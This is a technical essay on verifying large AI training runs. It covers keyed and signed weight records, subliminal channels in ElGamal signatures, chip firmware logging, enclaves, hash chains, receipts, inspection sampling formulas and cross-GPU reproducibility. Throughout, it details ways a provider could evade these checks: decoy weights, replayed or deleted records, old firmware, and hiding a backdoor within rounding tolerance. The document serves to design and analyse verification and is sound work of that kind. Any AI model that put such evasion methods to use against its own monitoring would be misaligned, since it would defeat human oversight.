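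With a signature, the provider can check each record before it leaves, but a valid signature can also carry a hidden message. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, starts with a signer that has two private keys whose signatures both pass the same public check. The signer uses one key to send a 0 and the other to send a 1, while an observer sees only valid signatures.

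*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery of these channels to a US plan from 1978. The plan would have let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Soviet inspectors needed messages with signatures that the United States could not forge. Ten hidden bits would have been enough to identify one silo.

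Some signature schemes leave room for much longer messages. In the scheme published by ElGamal, a large prime number p and a number ω are public. The signer picks a secret u and publishes k = ω^u mod p. To sign a message m, it chooses a random number r, computes

x = ω^r mod p

and finds the y for which

m = u·x + r·y (mod p−1)

The signature is the pair (x, y). To check it, anyone can confirm that k^x · x^y equals ω^m modulo p, since the left side is ω^(ux+ry). Every permitted r gives a different valid signature for the same message, and Simmons uses that freedom by making r the hidden message. A receiver who knows u recovers it as

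r = (m − u·x) / y (mod p−1)

For example, take p = 23, ω = 5 and u = 3, so that k = 10. To sign m = 10 and hide the number 7, the signer sets r = 7 and gets x = 17 and y = 13. The public check succeeds because 10¹⁷ · 17¹³ and 5¹⁰ both leave a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. The receiver recovers 7 by computing (10 − 51)/13 modulo 22.

With a 2,048-bit prime, each signature could hide up to about 256 bytes. Hourly records from 10,000 chips over 90 days would have room for 5.5 gigabytes, which is more than all of W. The receiver needs the private key u to read the message, so the provider has a second reason to keep it from the verifier. Even if the receiver lacks u, the recorder could leak a little by trying different values of r until the last eight bits of x matched a byte of the weights, which would take about 256 attempts.

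The parties can avoid most of this by choosing a scheme in which each message has only one valid signature under a given public key. The provider can check the record's other fields on its own, because it knows the chip and the step, has a clock, and can recompute the root from its copy of the weights.

### A private key in every chip

Shavit's design for AI chips uses no shared key. At a random moment, the firmware freezes the chip and copies its shard of the weights to the host processor, which saves the copy in the provider's storage. The firmware also hashes the shard. If the data centre has no connection to the outside world, the hash stays on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to. This version has no key to steal, but the verifier has to send an inspector to read the memory or have the chip brought to a neutral site.

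In the connected version, the chip signs the hash with its private key and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. The chip must wait for the server to acknowledge receipt before resuming work. If the server also signed its acknowledgement, the provider could keep it as proof in case the verifier later claimed that the hash had never arrived. Shavit does not ask for this, but Campbell and colleagues list proof of receipt among the services that a party to remote monitoring may want.

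The verifier has only the public keys, so it cannot sign a record in a chip's name. The chipmaker may be able to, because it could have kept copies of the private keys if it generated them at the factory, and it controls the firmware in any case. Shavit wants each chip to run only firmware signed by the chipmaker, and the chipmaker to sign only versions that log weights. Nvidia used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs. Chips must also refuse to return to older firmware that doesn't log weights. They may have to attest well before an inspection that they have the new version, since a provider might otherwise install it the day before.

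All of this fails if the chipmaker works with the provider. The chipmaker could, for example, supply firmware with a hidden way to switch off logging. Shavit calls this a particular concern when the provider is a powerful state, and leaves the problem open. Conversely, a provider whose chips come from the verifier's country fears that the chipmaker might sign firmware that leaks weights or invents records.

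Physical attacks on the chip are another risk, and Shavit relies on inspections to detect them. An inspector compares the serial number burned into the chip with the one on the verifier's list, reads the logged hashes and looks for damage, since most attacks on chip hardware leave marks that are hard to hide. Inspecting a sample of the chips is enough. Shavit calculates the sample size for a provider with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which logs its weights once every ten days on average. For a training run of about 10²⁵ operations, 771 inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of finding a chip that took part. For a run about 13 times as large, 60 inspections a year would give the same chance, because more of the chips would have to take part.

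### Installing a key and tying it to one device

A valid signature shows which private key made it, but the verifier also has to know which chip holds that key. If the verifier asks for chip 17's public key over the provider's network, the provider could generate a key pair on a laptop, send that public key, and then sign any records it liked as if they came from chip 17.

To avoid transporting a secret key, the chip usually generates its own key pair at the factory and exports only the public key. The chipmaker signs a certificate that links this public key to the chip's serial number. If the verifier does not trust the chipmaker, its inspector can read the public key directly from the chip before sealing the device.

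A shared key has to be delivered to the recorder. The verifier can load K at its own premises and ship the recorder in a sealed case. It can also check the recorder's attestation remotely and then send K over a network, encrypted so that only that recorder can read it. Each recorder needs a different key. If 10,000 recorders shared one, any of them could have produced a given tag, so the chip identity in a record would be little evidence of which recorder made it.

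The recorder's enclosure helps keep the key in one device. In a sensor design by Sandia National Laboratories (2019), the enclosure destroys the private key when it detects tampering, so an intruder should not be able to move the key to another device. But the enclosure cannot show where the device is. Campbell and colleagues note that seismic data are practically worthless if the monitor does not know where the seismometer is. Similarly, a weight record is of little use if the recorder is attached to an idle chip.

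Devices in service for years also need new keys occasionally. In *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999), Sandia demonstrated a command that makes a monitoring station change its key pair and return the new public key. A provider could abuse such a command to get its own public key onto the verifier's list. Draelos, in *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, advises authenticating the commands sent to stations as well as the data they return. The recorder should also sign its new public key with the old private key, so the verifier can see that both belong to the same device.

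### Arrangements that protect a client

A company that pays a cloud provider to train a model wants to know that it received the model it ordered. *GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) uses an enclave, a protected region of an Intel processor whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read or secretly alter. The company checks the enclave's attestation, then sends the enclave the key to an encrypted data set. The enclave decrypts the data and passes them to an ordinary GPU, which the provider may control. At each training step, the enclave selects the batch, the GPU returns the gradients, and the enclave updates the weights itself.

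The enclave also recomputes some steps at random to see whether the GPU gave honest answers. It limits the size of every gradient as well, so a provider that wants to plant a hidden behaviour in the model has to cheat in many steps and is more likely to be caught. If the enclave finds no deviation by the end, it signs

H(H(W) ‖ version number ‖ H(data set) ‖ client's public key)

with a private key that never leaves it. Anyone with the enclave's public key can check that these weights came from this data set. The client cannot sign such a statement itself, so the provider has some protection against a false complaint.

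GOAT also uses a secret key. The enclave authenticates its snapshots of the weights with a key derived from its session key and the step number, and it checks them with the same key when it recomputes a step. The enclave could use this key to fabricate snapshots, but that does no harm here because it is checking its own records.

In this design, the recorder computes the weights itself, so it doesn't depend on anyone else's report of them. But every update has to pass through the enclave. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues report training 2 to 20 times as fast as with an enclave that verifies every step, but they tested image classifiers on one processor and one GPU. A single enclave seems unlikely to keep up with thousands of chips. They also assume that the attacker cannot get inside the processor package, which is reasonable if the attacker is a cloud company with other customers but a weak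 assumption if it is a state that owns the building.

In *VeriDL* (Dong, Zhang and Wang, 2021), the client keeps the secret and uses it to authenticate the training data instead of the weights. The client chooses a secret number s and publishes v = g^s, where g is a public element of a mathematical group. It computes a digest d of each training example, signs it as d^s, and multiplies all the signatures into one short value γ. The provider trains the model and returns it with a proof that includes encoded versions of the examples.

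A third party, which never receives the original data, checks the encoded examples against γ. It uses a pairing, a function e for which e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(ab). It follows that e(d, v) equals e(d^s, g), so the third party can test the signatures using v, without knowing s. It multiplies e(d, v) over all the examples and compares the result with e(γ, g).

The published description defines d as a number, but the pairing needs a group element. Converting the number to g^d, as a programmer might, would break the scheme, because (g^d)^s equals v^d, which anyone can compute from the public key. The digest function has to produce group elements directly. The encoding can also reveal training data. The proof contains g^x for each feature x of each example, so if x is a pixel's brightness between 0 and 255, the checker can find it by trying all 256 values.

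The rest of the check concerns the end of training. The provider reports the model's error on the data when it claims to have finished and again after one more round of training. The checker confirms both figures and accepts the model if they are nearly equal, which indicates that training has converged. This suits the main concern of Dong and colleagues, which is providers that stop early to save money, but it does not show what happened earlier in training. A provider could pass this test by training on other data first and then on the client's data until the error levelled off.

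The signature also depends on the client being honest. VeriDL was designed to protect a client from its provider, not to protect the public from both. If the two are training a forbidden model together, the client can sign the forbidden data, so a regulator who suspects them can't rely on the signature.

### Plain hashes that both sides can see

The network taps designed by Cankaya and colleagues use no key, so nobody has to hold one. Their device sends its hashes of the data centre's traffic to the verifier over a dedicated optical fibre. The verifier accepts them because they come from a hash processor it relies on, over a line it can observe. The provider could compute the same hashes, but it could not put false ones on the line unnoticed.

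A splitter on the fibre sends part of the light to the provider. The splitter has no processor, and optical isolators prevent the provider from sending anything back towards the verifier through its branch. The provider has the traffic, so it can recompute every hash and see at once whether anything other than the hashes is leaving. If the hashes were keyed, the provider would need the key to make this check.

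The timing of each hash's release could still carry a message, so a second device, controlled by the provider, releases the hashes on a regular schedule. The verifier's hash processor watches this device's output through another splitter to check that the hashes are unchanged. Some header fields in the traffic need random values, and whichever side chose them could use them as a code. So both sides commit to a number before revealing it, and the device combines them with exclusive or, which prevents either side from steering the result.

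Cankaya and colleagues chose this design because they doubt that two rival states could agree on a chip that both trust. They cite a survey of methods for verifying chip design and manufacture, which concluded that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary could alter a circuit in ways that are very hard to see, or swap one piece of silicon for another inside the package, and no software update could fix either change.

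Plain hashes still don't let an outsider settle a dispute over which hash the provider sent. If the verifier claims to have received one hash and the provider's copy shows another, a judge has two conflicting logs and no signature on either. The two sides could guard against this by signing each other's logs every day while the logs still match.

The device exists only as a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. The device also depends on physical guards to ensure that the data centre has no other connection. A recorder could cover weights as well as traffic by sending weight roots over the same kind of fibre, and the provider could check them against its own snapshots. But an optical splitter cannot read a chip's memory and captures weights only when one chip sends them to another. A recorder that takes snapshots from memory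 therefore still needs a component inside or right beside the chip that both sides are willing to trust.

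## Swapped, replayed and missing records

Even if both sides agree on such a component and nobody ever extracts its key, the provider can still cheat while every tag the verifier sees is genuine. It can put harmless weights into memory just before a snapshot, submit last month's record as today's, or delete an incriminating record.

### Decoy weights

If a recorder takes a snapshot every hour, on the hour, a provider can train a forbidden model while keeping a decoy, a set of weights from a permitted run, elsewhere in the chip's memory. Its software swaps the two sets shortly before the hour and swaps them back once the recorder has finished. If each set takes up four gigabytes, a swap moves 16 gigabytes, because the chip has to read and write both. At a memory bandwidth of one terabyte per second, that takes 16 milliseconds. Two swaps an hour take up less than 0.001 per cent of the provider's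 training time.

The decoy has to come from a real run, because the verifier may later demand a transcript for it. The provider could meet this requirement without much difficulty. In large runs, many chips hold identical copies of the same weights and work on different data, so the provider could train a permitted model on a tenth of its chips and display the result on all of them. But the declared run would look slow for so many chips, and Baker and colleagues list this among the signs of undeclared work.

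The random timing of snapshots in Shavit's design defeats this kind of exchange. At every clock cycle, the firmware has a very small chance of interrupting the chip to take a snapshot. On a chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles per second, a probability of about 8 in 10¹⁶ per cycle would give one snapshot every ten days on average. Nine days without a snapshot do not make one on the tenth any more likely, so the provider cannot predict when to have the decoy in place. Suppose the provider runs 1,000 chips for 90 days and works on the forbidden model only one per cent of the time. On average, 90 snapshots would capture that model, and the chance that none would is e⁻⁹⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁹.

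The interrupt has to stop the provider's software at once, because 16 milliseconds of warning would be enough to swap the weights. Shavit also considers having a server trusted by the verifier decide when a chip takes a snapshot. This arrangement is vulnerable because the server's request has to pass through the provider's network, where the provider can delay it while swapping the weights. Light takes 16 milliseconds to travel through about 3,200 kilometres of optical fibre, so the delay would hardly stand out on a long connection.

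Random interrupts also slow down training on a large cluster. If each chip takes a snapshot once every ten days, 10,000 chips take 1,000 snapshots a day. Chips that train one model together have to wait for each other, so if each snapshot takes a second, the whole run loses 1,000 seconds a day, or 1.2 per cent of its time. With 100,000 chips, it would lose nearly 12 per cent. Shavit therefore wants snapshots to be as rare as reliable detection allows.

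### A secret timetable

With purely random interrupts, the verifier does not know how many records to expect either. A keyed hash offers a way round this. Let K_s be a second secret key, which the recorder and the verifier share and use only for timing. After record n, the recorder computes HMAC(K_s, chip identity ‖ n), reads the first 64 bits as a fraction u between 0 and 1, and takes the next snapshot after

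w = −ln(u) / f

days, where f is the average number of snapshots per day. With f = 0.1, a fraction of 0.5 means a wait of 6.9 days and a fraction of 0.9 a wait of 25 hours. To someone without K_s, the waiting times look just like those of random interrupts. The verifier can work out the whole timetable in advance and ask about any snapshot that fails to arrive.

All the recorders in a run could also follow the same timetable. They would then freeze together, once every ten days on average instead of 1,000 times a day, and their shards would all come from the same training step. But a provider that extracted K_s from one recorder would know the snapshot times of every chip, so although it still could not make tags, it would no longer need to.

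### Which memory holds the weights

Taking snapshots at random times doesn't stop the provider from cheating if it can tell the recorder where to look. Different training programs keep the weights in different regions of memory. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory could hold a shard of the forbidden model at one address and a four-gigabyte decoy at another. If the provider declared the decoy to be the weights, the recorder would tag the decoy.

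Shavit suggests logging the declared regions together with a copy of the compiled program. The verifier could later match this copy to the provider's source code and work out where the program puts the weights. Changes to standard libraries such as PyTorch might make this easier. But providers may refuse to show their source code, so the comparison would need its own confidential procedure. A stricter option is for a server that the verifier trusts to inspect and sign each program before a chip may run it, much as Apple's App Store does for iPhones.

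Baker and colleagues outline a scheme in which the provider declares the locations of weights and data when it loads a job. System software then checks the declaration against the code and the movement of data. In training, for example, the weights are involved in all-reduce operations, in which chips combine their numbers and all receive the result. A provider could try to disguise the weights, perhaps by adding a secret mask to them in memory and subtracting it just before each use. Baker and colleagues list verifying the locations despite such tricks as an open research problem.

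Liu and Sharma avoid much of the search. JAX and PyTorch, the two main programming frameworks for training, can compile a training step into a self-contained program that takes the weights, the optimiser's state and a batch of data as inputs and returns the updated values. The recorder extracts this program, so it can identify which input is the weights, and re-executes randomly selected steps to check that the program leads from one recorded state to the next. A decoy would fail this check unless someone had trained it with the declared program. The check links the recorded weights to a program but does not show whether the chip also ran a different one. Liu and Sharma describe their protection of the surrounding Python software, which the trainer could otherwise alter during the run, as only a best effort.

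The recorder could use its secret key to choose where in memory to sample, as well as when. If the hidden shard occupies 4 of 80 gigabytes, a small piece of memory chosen at random has a 1/20 probability of lying in it. With sixty pieces, the probability that at least one comes from the shard is 95 per cent. The provider would have to account for each piece, and the verifier would still have to tell disguised weights from the many temporary values that fill a chip's memory during training.

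Some chips do not run training. Shavit gives climate modelling as an example and sees no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish such jobs from training. Until someone finds one, the verifier has to exempt some chips, and its conclusions apply only to the chips the provider allows it to monitor. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of weight logging on chips as medium and estimate that it is one to five years away. They think it is probably worth attempting even on existing chips.

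### Old records offered as new

Each record carries a time so that an old one can be recognised, but the time comes from a clock inside the provider's building. If the clock resets when the power fails, the provider can restart the recorder until new records carry the same times as old ones, and then submit the old records in their place.

A counter is more robust. For each snapshot, the recorder adds one to a stored number and writes the result into the record, which grows from 72 to 80 bytes. If the last record from chip 17 had the number 211, the verifier accepts 212 and rejects 208. If it receives 213 instead, it asks for the missing 212. The recorder has to increase the counter before it reads the weights. Otherwise a provider that noticed the freeze could cut the power before the recorder finished, and the next snapshot would get the same number.

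A provider could blame the resulting gap on a hardware failure. Using Meta's figures for training Llama 3, Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. If 10,000 chips each take nine one-second snapshots over 90 days, the snapshots take 25 GPU-hours in total. The chance that a failure interrupts any of them is about 1 in 2,000. Even one interruption is therefore suspicious, unless taking a snapshot makes chips crash.

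The counter must never go backwards. If it is stored in an ordinary file, the provider can set it back by restoring an older copy. Baker and colleagues propose using fuses, which a chip can burn but not repair, or other on-chip memory that can only count up. This memory would record how many certificates (signed statements about the chip's work) the chip has produced.

An inspector can then ask the chip for that number. If the chip has made 212 records, the provider could answer with a signed statement from last month that gives the number as 180, and the inspector wouldn't notice that the last 32 were missing. To prevent this, the inspector includes a nonce in each request, and the chip signs it along with the number. A random 16-byte nonce will practically never repeat, so an old answer won't contain the new nonce. Unlike a counter, a nonce requires an exchange with the inspector every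 time.

Both methods show that a record is new, but not that the weights in it are new. The provider could load last month's weights, change one bit and obtain a new root with the next number and a valid tag. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested a related trick on a system for checking training runs in scientific research. Their forger stopped training early and filled the rest of its log by repeating the statistics from its last genuine pass through the data, with a little random noise added. A test for repeated entries missed this because the noise made each entry different. Three statistical detectors did little better than chance, scoring a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56 per cent of the time. Only re-running randomly chosen segments of the training exposed the forger.

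### Old firmware

A chip that checks only signatures will load old firmware that lacks weight logging, because the chipmaker's signature on it is still valid. Rollback protection prevents this by giving every version a number and storing the lowest permitted number in fuses. When the chip updates from version 6 to version 7, it burns a fuse and no longer loads version 6.

The verifier also wants to know that the right firmware was running the whole time, not just on the day of the inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest a hardware counter that goes up by one every clock cycle the chip runs without properly signed firmware. If the counter has not moved since the last inspection, the chip has done no unrecorded work. The counter must be large enough that it can't wrap around to its old value between inspections. At 1.5 billion cycles per second, a 32-bit counter would wrap around in under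 three seconds, while a 64-bit counter would take about 390 years.

They also suggest keeping the chip powered continuously. At start-up, the verifier gives the chip an encrypted password, which the chip holds only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. If the chip can later return the password, it has not restarted and so could not have started other firmware. The verifier could also request attestation at random times and require a quick answer, but this may not be possible in a data centre that is cut off from outside networks.

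Many chips let their owner switch off the signature check. A firmware update could probably remove that option, but Baker and colleagues point out that hardware companies have tried this before and left exploitable flaws.

### Deleted and reordered records

A verifier that receives every record can find gaps by looking at the counter. In a hash chain, each tag also covers the tag before it, so a verifier that keeps only the latest tag can later check the whole history:

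T_n = HMAC(K, R_n ‖ T_(n−1))

The chain begins with a value T_0 that the verifier knows, such as a tag the recorder made over a nonce on the day of its installation. Suppose chip 17 makes three records: R_1 at step 30,000, R_2 at step 40,000 and R_3 at step 50,000. The tags are

T_1 = HMAC(K, R_1 ‖ T_0)

T_2 = HMAC(K, R_2 ‖ T_1)

T_3 = HMAC(K, R_3 ‖ T_2)

The provider hands over records with their tags, and the verifier recomputes each tag from the record and the tag before it:

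| Records submitted | Result |
|---|---|
| R_1, R_2, R_3 | All three tags match |
| R_1, R_3 | HMAC(K, R_3 ‖ T_1) differs from T_3 |
| R_2, R_3 | HMAC(K, R_2 ‖ T_0) differs from T_2 |
| R_2, R_1, R_3 | HMAC(K, R_2 ‖ T_0) differs from T_2 |
| R_1, R_2 | Both tags match |

To hide R_2 and keep R_3, the provider would need a tag for R_3 ‖ T_1. The recorder never made one, so the provider would have to forge it.

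The last row of the table shows that the method can miss records deleted from the end of the chain. Each tag covers only the records up to that point, so the shortened chain is identical to one left by an honest recorder that stopped after its second snapshot. A provider that began forbidden work shortly before step 40,000 can delete R_2 and R_3, submit R_1 and claim that the chip was idle afterwards. A verifier that already holds T_3 would notice the deletion, but one seeing the chain for the first time would not.

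Liu and Sharma fix both ends of their chain of signed records, and the signing key changes after each record. The verifier knows the starting weights, and the finished model must appear in the chain. A short summary of the weights after each step must also match the summary before the next step. A provider that publishes its final model therefore cannot hide the last thousand steps. It could still hand over the model from step 40,000 as the finished one and keep the later model secret.

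Nguyen and colleagues' protocol does not yet have these links. They acknowledge that someone could log segments from one run and submit the model from another. The verifier could prevent this by comparing the hash of each segment's final weights with the hash of the next segment's starting weights, and the last segment's final hash with the hash of the submitted model.

### Receipts

The requirement in Shavit's connected design that a chip wait for a server's acknowledgement closes the gap at the end of the chain. With keyed tags, the exchange could run as follows:

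1. The recorder freezes the chip, hashes the weights and sends R_n and T_n to the verifier's server.
2. The server recomputes the tag, using the value of T_(n−1) that it already holds, and stores the new record.
3. The server returns a receipt, which is itself a tag computed over T_n with a separate key.
4. The recorder checks the receipt and lets the chip resume.

If the provider blocks the record or the receipt, the chip does no more work, so the server can be missing at most the latest record from each chip. The provider cannot delete anything the server has already stored. The receipt needs its own tag because the provider could otherwise forge a receipt, discard the record and let the chip continue. Since T_n is different every time, it also serves as a nonce, so an old receipt will not release the chip after a new snapshot.

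Providers may find this hard to accept, because a network fault would halt the run and a verifier could halt it by withholding receipts. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which a chip loses some of its functions if no confirmation arrives within a set period. With a period of one day, the provider could hide at most about a day of full-speed work on each chip. They also advise caution with any verification method that can shut chips down, and suggest that several parties should have to approve a shutdown.

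In a data centre without outside connections, an inspector can read the number of records from the chip, or the verifier can add up computing time. Suppose each record includes the number of chip-hours it covers. If 10,000 chips ran for 90 days, they worked for 21.6 million chip-hours. If the surviving records cover only 18 million, the provider has to explain the other 3.6 million. Adding up computing time only works if the verifier has separate evidence that the chips were running, such as power meter readings, and if the provider cannot secretly run them faster than their rated speed.

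A provider might connect a few chips without recorders to a monitored cluster and send the forbidden part of the work to them. This would leave no gap in any chain. To prevent it, Baker and colleagues suggest that monitored chips exchange data only with chips that can show a certificate signed by the verifier.

### How many records to check

Even when all the records have arrived, the verifier can afford to re-execute only a few of the training segments between them. If a fraction p of the records is false, k independent random choices are all true with probability (1 − p)^k. This gives the earlier formula for the chance of finding at least one false record:

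1 − (1 − p)^k

With the 3,200 checks of Cankaya and colleagues and p = 0.001, the chance that the verifier misses every false record is (1 − 0.001)^3,200, or about 4 per cent. This confirms their figure of 96 per cent for catching at least one. The total number of records does not affect the result, so 3,200 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million. The verifier's chances are slightly better if it never picks the same record twice.

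The formula also gives the number of checks for a desired probability. For 95 per cent, the verifier needs about 3/p checks, and for 99 per cent about 4.6/p. If the provider halves the number of false records, the verifier therefore needs twice as many checks.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the same formula with experiments on three kinds of small neural network, with up to 500,000 weights each. The forger skipped the last part of training, and the verifier re-executed ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps:

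| Share of training skipped | Forgers that should pass, at most | Forgers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49 per cent came from one type of network, where 22 of 45 forged runs passed. In 21 of them, the ten draws missed the fabricated segments. In the other, the verifier drew the segment in which the forger had stopped, but the forger had computed 35 of that segment's 50 steps and the result was close enough to pass. The formula doesn't account for this case because it assumes that a false record always fails its check. The verifier would need to draw 29 segments to catch 95 per cent of forgers that skip a tenth of the run.

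Random checks limit how much of a run can be false, but they are poor at finding a single bad segment. In these experiments, the chance of drawing one particular segment was between 1.5 and 12 per cent. That may be high enough to catch a forbidden run that lasts for weeks, but it is too low to protect against someone who needs only one altered segment to plant a hidden behaviour in a model.

The provider must also not learn the choices too early. Nguyen and colleagues reveal them after each pass through the data so that the provider can delete everything else, which reduces storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But once all ten choices have been revealed, the provider knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. On average, the last of ten random choices falls ten elevenths of the way through, so the provider could cheat in the final eleventh. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this, because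 the forgers in their experiments ignored the choices.

They suggest deciding separately whether to check each segment, always with the same small probability, so that past choices can't be used to predict future ones. Liu and Sharma already do this for single steps. Their program signs the record of each step before deciding whether to re-execute it. If it checks one per cent of the steps, it has a 95 per cent chance of catching a trainer that alters 300 of them.

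### How many chips to inspect

When the logs stay on the chips, the verifier has to choose chips rather than records. Shavit calculates how many it must inspect in each monitoring period:

s = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − (H / (a·T·C)) · (1 − e^(−f·T_m))) · (T_m / T)

The symbols mean:

- s: the number of chips to inspect in each period
- P: the desired probability of finding at least one chip with a snapshot from the run
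- H: the size of the run, in operations
- a: the number of operations one chip performs per day
- T: the length of the run, in days
- C: the number of chips the provider owns
- f: the average number of snapshots per chip per day
- T_m: the length of a monitoring period, in days, and the time the verifier allows itself to find the run after it ends

This is the formula for checking records again, solved for the number of checks. The provider needs at least H/(aT) chips to finish in time, so a randomly chosen chip took part with probability H/(aTC). A chip that took part logged at least one snapshot with probability 1 − e^(−f·T_m). The product of these two probabilities replaces p. The final factor, T_m/T, spreads the inspections over several periods if the run lasts longer than one.

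The earlier figure of 771 inspections a year comes from the row of Shavit's table for a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. The chip is Nvidia's H100, a leading model when the paper appeared in 2023, with 10¹⁵ operations per second or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ per day. The run therefore takes about 115,000 chip-days. To finish it in 30 days, the provider needs 3,819 chips, which is 3.82 per cent of a stock of 100,000. With f = 0.1 and T_m = 30, a chip in the run has a snapshot with probability 1 − e⁻³, or 0.950, and the product is 0.0363. For P = 0.9 the equation gives

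s = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.0363) = −2.303 / −0.0370 = 62.3

inspections every 30 days, or 758 a year rather than 771. The table's figures fit a common approximation that replaces ln(1 − x) with −x, which gives a few more inspections than necessary. The difference grows with the size of the run:

| Run | Operations | H100s needed for 30 days | Inspections a year, Shavit's table | Inspections a year, full equation |
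|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 121 | 24,300 | 24,300 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 988 | 2,980 | 2,970 |
| Chinchilla-280B (projected) | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 3,819 | 771 | 758 |
| Chinchilla-1T (projected) | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 48,997 | 60 | 45 |

All rows assume a stock of 100,000 chips and 2023 hardware. If chips do three times as much work per day, a run of the same size needs a third as many, and the verifier has to inspect about three times as many chips to find one of them. Shavit allows for this in a worldwide estimate that assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Finding a run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

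The guarantee applies only to runs of at least 2H operations. A snapshot from the first H operations doesn't prove a violation, because a permitted run could have produced it and then stopped. To catch every run above a legal limit, the verifier has to set H to half that limit, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

Training on fewer chips for longer does little to help a provider avoid detection. Each inspection is less likely to find one of those chips, but the run spans more monitoring periods. Shavit finds that stretching a run by a factor of up to 100 lowers the probability of detection by less than 5 per cent. For a run that would otherwise use a fifth of the provider's chips, the probability falls from 90 to 87 per cent. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely, because the same number of snapshots is spread across more chips.

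Sharing the work with other companies is a more promising way for a provider to avoid detection. If ten companies each contribute a tenth of the chips, an inspector who visits only one company has a much smaller chance of finding any of those chips. The verifier would have to treat all the companies as a single provider and sample from their combined stock. Shavit expects this to be practical only for the very largest runs, and it requires a complete list of who owns which chips.

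## Checking weights that cannot be reproduced exactly

The verifier must re-execute the training between the records it samples. The resulting weights may differ slightly from the logged ones even if the provider is honest, because the verifier's chips may round and add numbers differently from the provider's.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Chips usually store weights in 16 or 32 bits, so they round almost every result to the nearest number the format can hold. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the order of addition changes the result, using three 16-bit numbers: a = 65,504, b = −65,504 and c = 1. Adding a and b first gives 0, and adding c then gives 1. Adding b and c first gives −65,503, which the format cannot hold because its numbers of that size are 32 apart. The chip rounds it to −65,504, and adding a then gives 0.

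Matrix multiplications consist of long sums, and different GPUs add the terms in different orders. Badash and colleagues worked out the order of addition in the matrix units of several Nvidia chips. For 16 products of 16-bit numbers, chips of the A100's generation add eight to the running total and then the other eight, while chips of the newer H100's generation add all 16 at once.

These small differences build up. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings. Each type reproduced its own results exactly, but the final weights differed across the three types.

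Changing even the last bit of one weight changes about half the bits of the file's hash. The verifier therefore cannot tell from two unequal hashes whether the weights differ by one rounding error or belong to unrelated models.

### Matching a file and matching a computation

The verifier can still check a stored snapshot exactly against its tag, because copying a file involves no arithmetic on the weights. An unaltered copy from step 40,000 gives the recorded root on any machine, so the verifier should allow no tolerance in this check.

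Re-execution computes new weights that may differ slightly from the logged ones, so comparing them may require a tolerance. If the provider still has the snapshots from both ends of a segment, the verifier can check each snapshot exactly against its tag and use the tolerance only to compare the later snapshot with the re-executed weights.

Badash and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could hide small but harmful changes within the tolerance. Researchers have shown how to exploit the tolerance in an earlier scheme, proof-of-learning.

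### Making the results identical

Srivastava and colleagues aim to remove the differences between the two sides' results altogether. Both sides compute in 64 bits and round to 32 bits after every layer, which usually discards the discrepancies. But if the two results lie on either side of a rounding boundary, they round to different values.

Suppose, for simplicity, that both sides round to whole numbers. If the provider's chip computes 2.4999 and the verifier's computes 2.5001, the provider gets 2 and the verifier gets 3. To prevent this mismatch, the provider logs that it rounded down, and the verifier rounds down too. But copying the direction can also cause a mismatch. If the provider computes 2.0001 and the verifier computes 1.9999, both would round to 2 on their own, but a verifier that copied "down" would get 1. So the provider logs a direction only if its result is far enough from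 the rounded value, and otherwise logs "ignore".

Each log entry has three possible values, so five entries fit into a byte, because 3⁵ is 243. Srivastava and colleagues tested the method by training ResNet-50, an image classifier, for 100 passes through 50,000 images, and by fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 on Shakespeare. The provider and verifier ended up with identical weights for every pairing of the three GPU types, which rounding without the log did not achieve.

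| Model | Weights | Compressed log per step | Corrections by the verifier per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23 million | 96 MB | about 25 |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 20 MB | about 21 |

The log for a single step of training ResNet-50 is slightly larger than the model itself, which takes 92 megabytes at 32 bits per weight. Logs for all 78,200 steps would take about 7.5 terabytes. The method saves much more space for GPT-2, where Srivastava and colleagues report that storing the weights at every step takes 2.78 gigabytes. Fewer than one log entry in four million led to a correction, but the provider cannot tell in advance which entries the verifier will need. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the provider and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the verifier.

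A provider could also log false directions. If it knows the verifier's GPU, it can find the n results in a run that lie near a boundary, compute the 2ⁿ models that different choices of direction would produce, and pick the one it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to let the provider plant a chosen backdoor, since all these models come from the agreed data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to later work. Their correction does not test whether the verifier's own result is near the boundary. The verifier should add that test, because without it a false log could shift values that are not near a boundary.

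*Verde*, a later paper by Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), does without the log. It introduces RepOps, a software library that makes every GPU add numbers in the same order. The paper reports that RepOps slows large matrix multiplications by less than 30 per cent and the training of a language model with about a billion weights by around 60 per cent.

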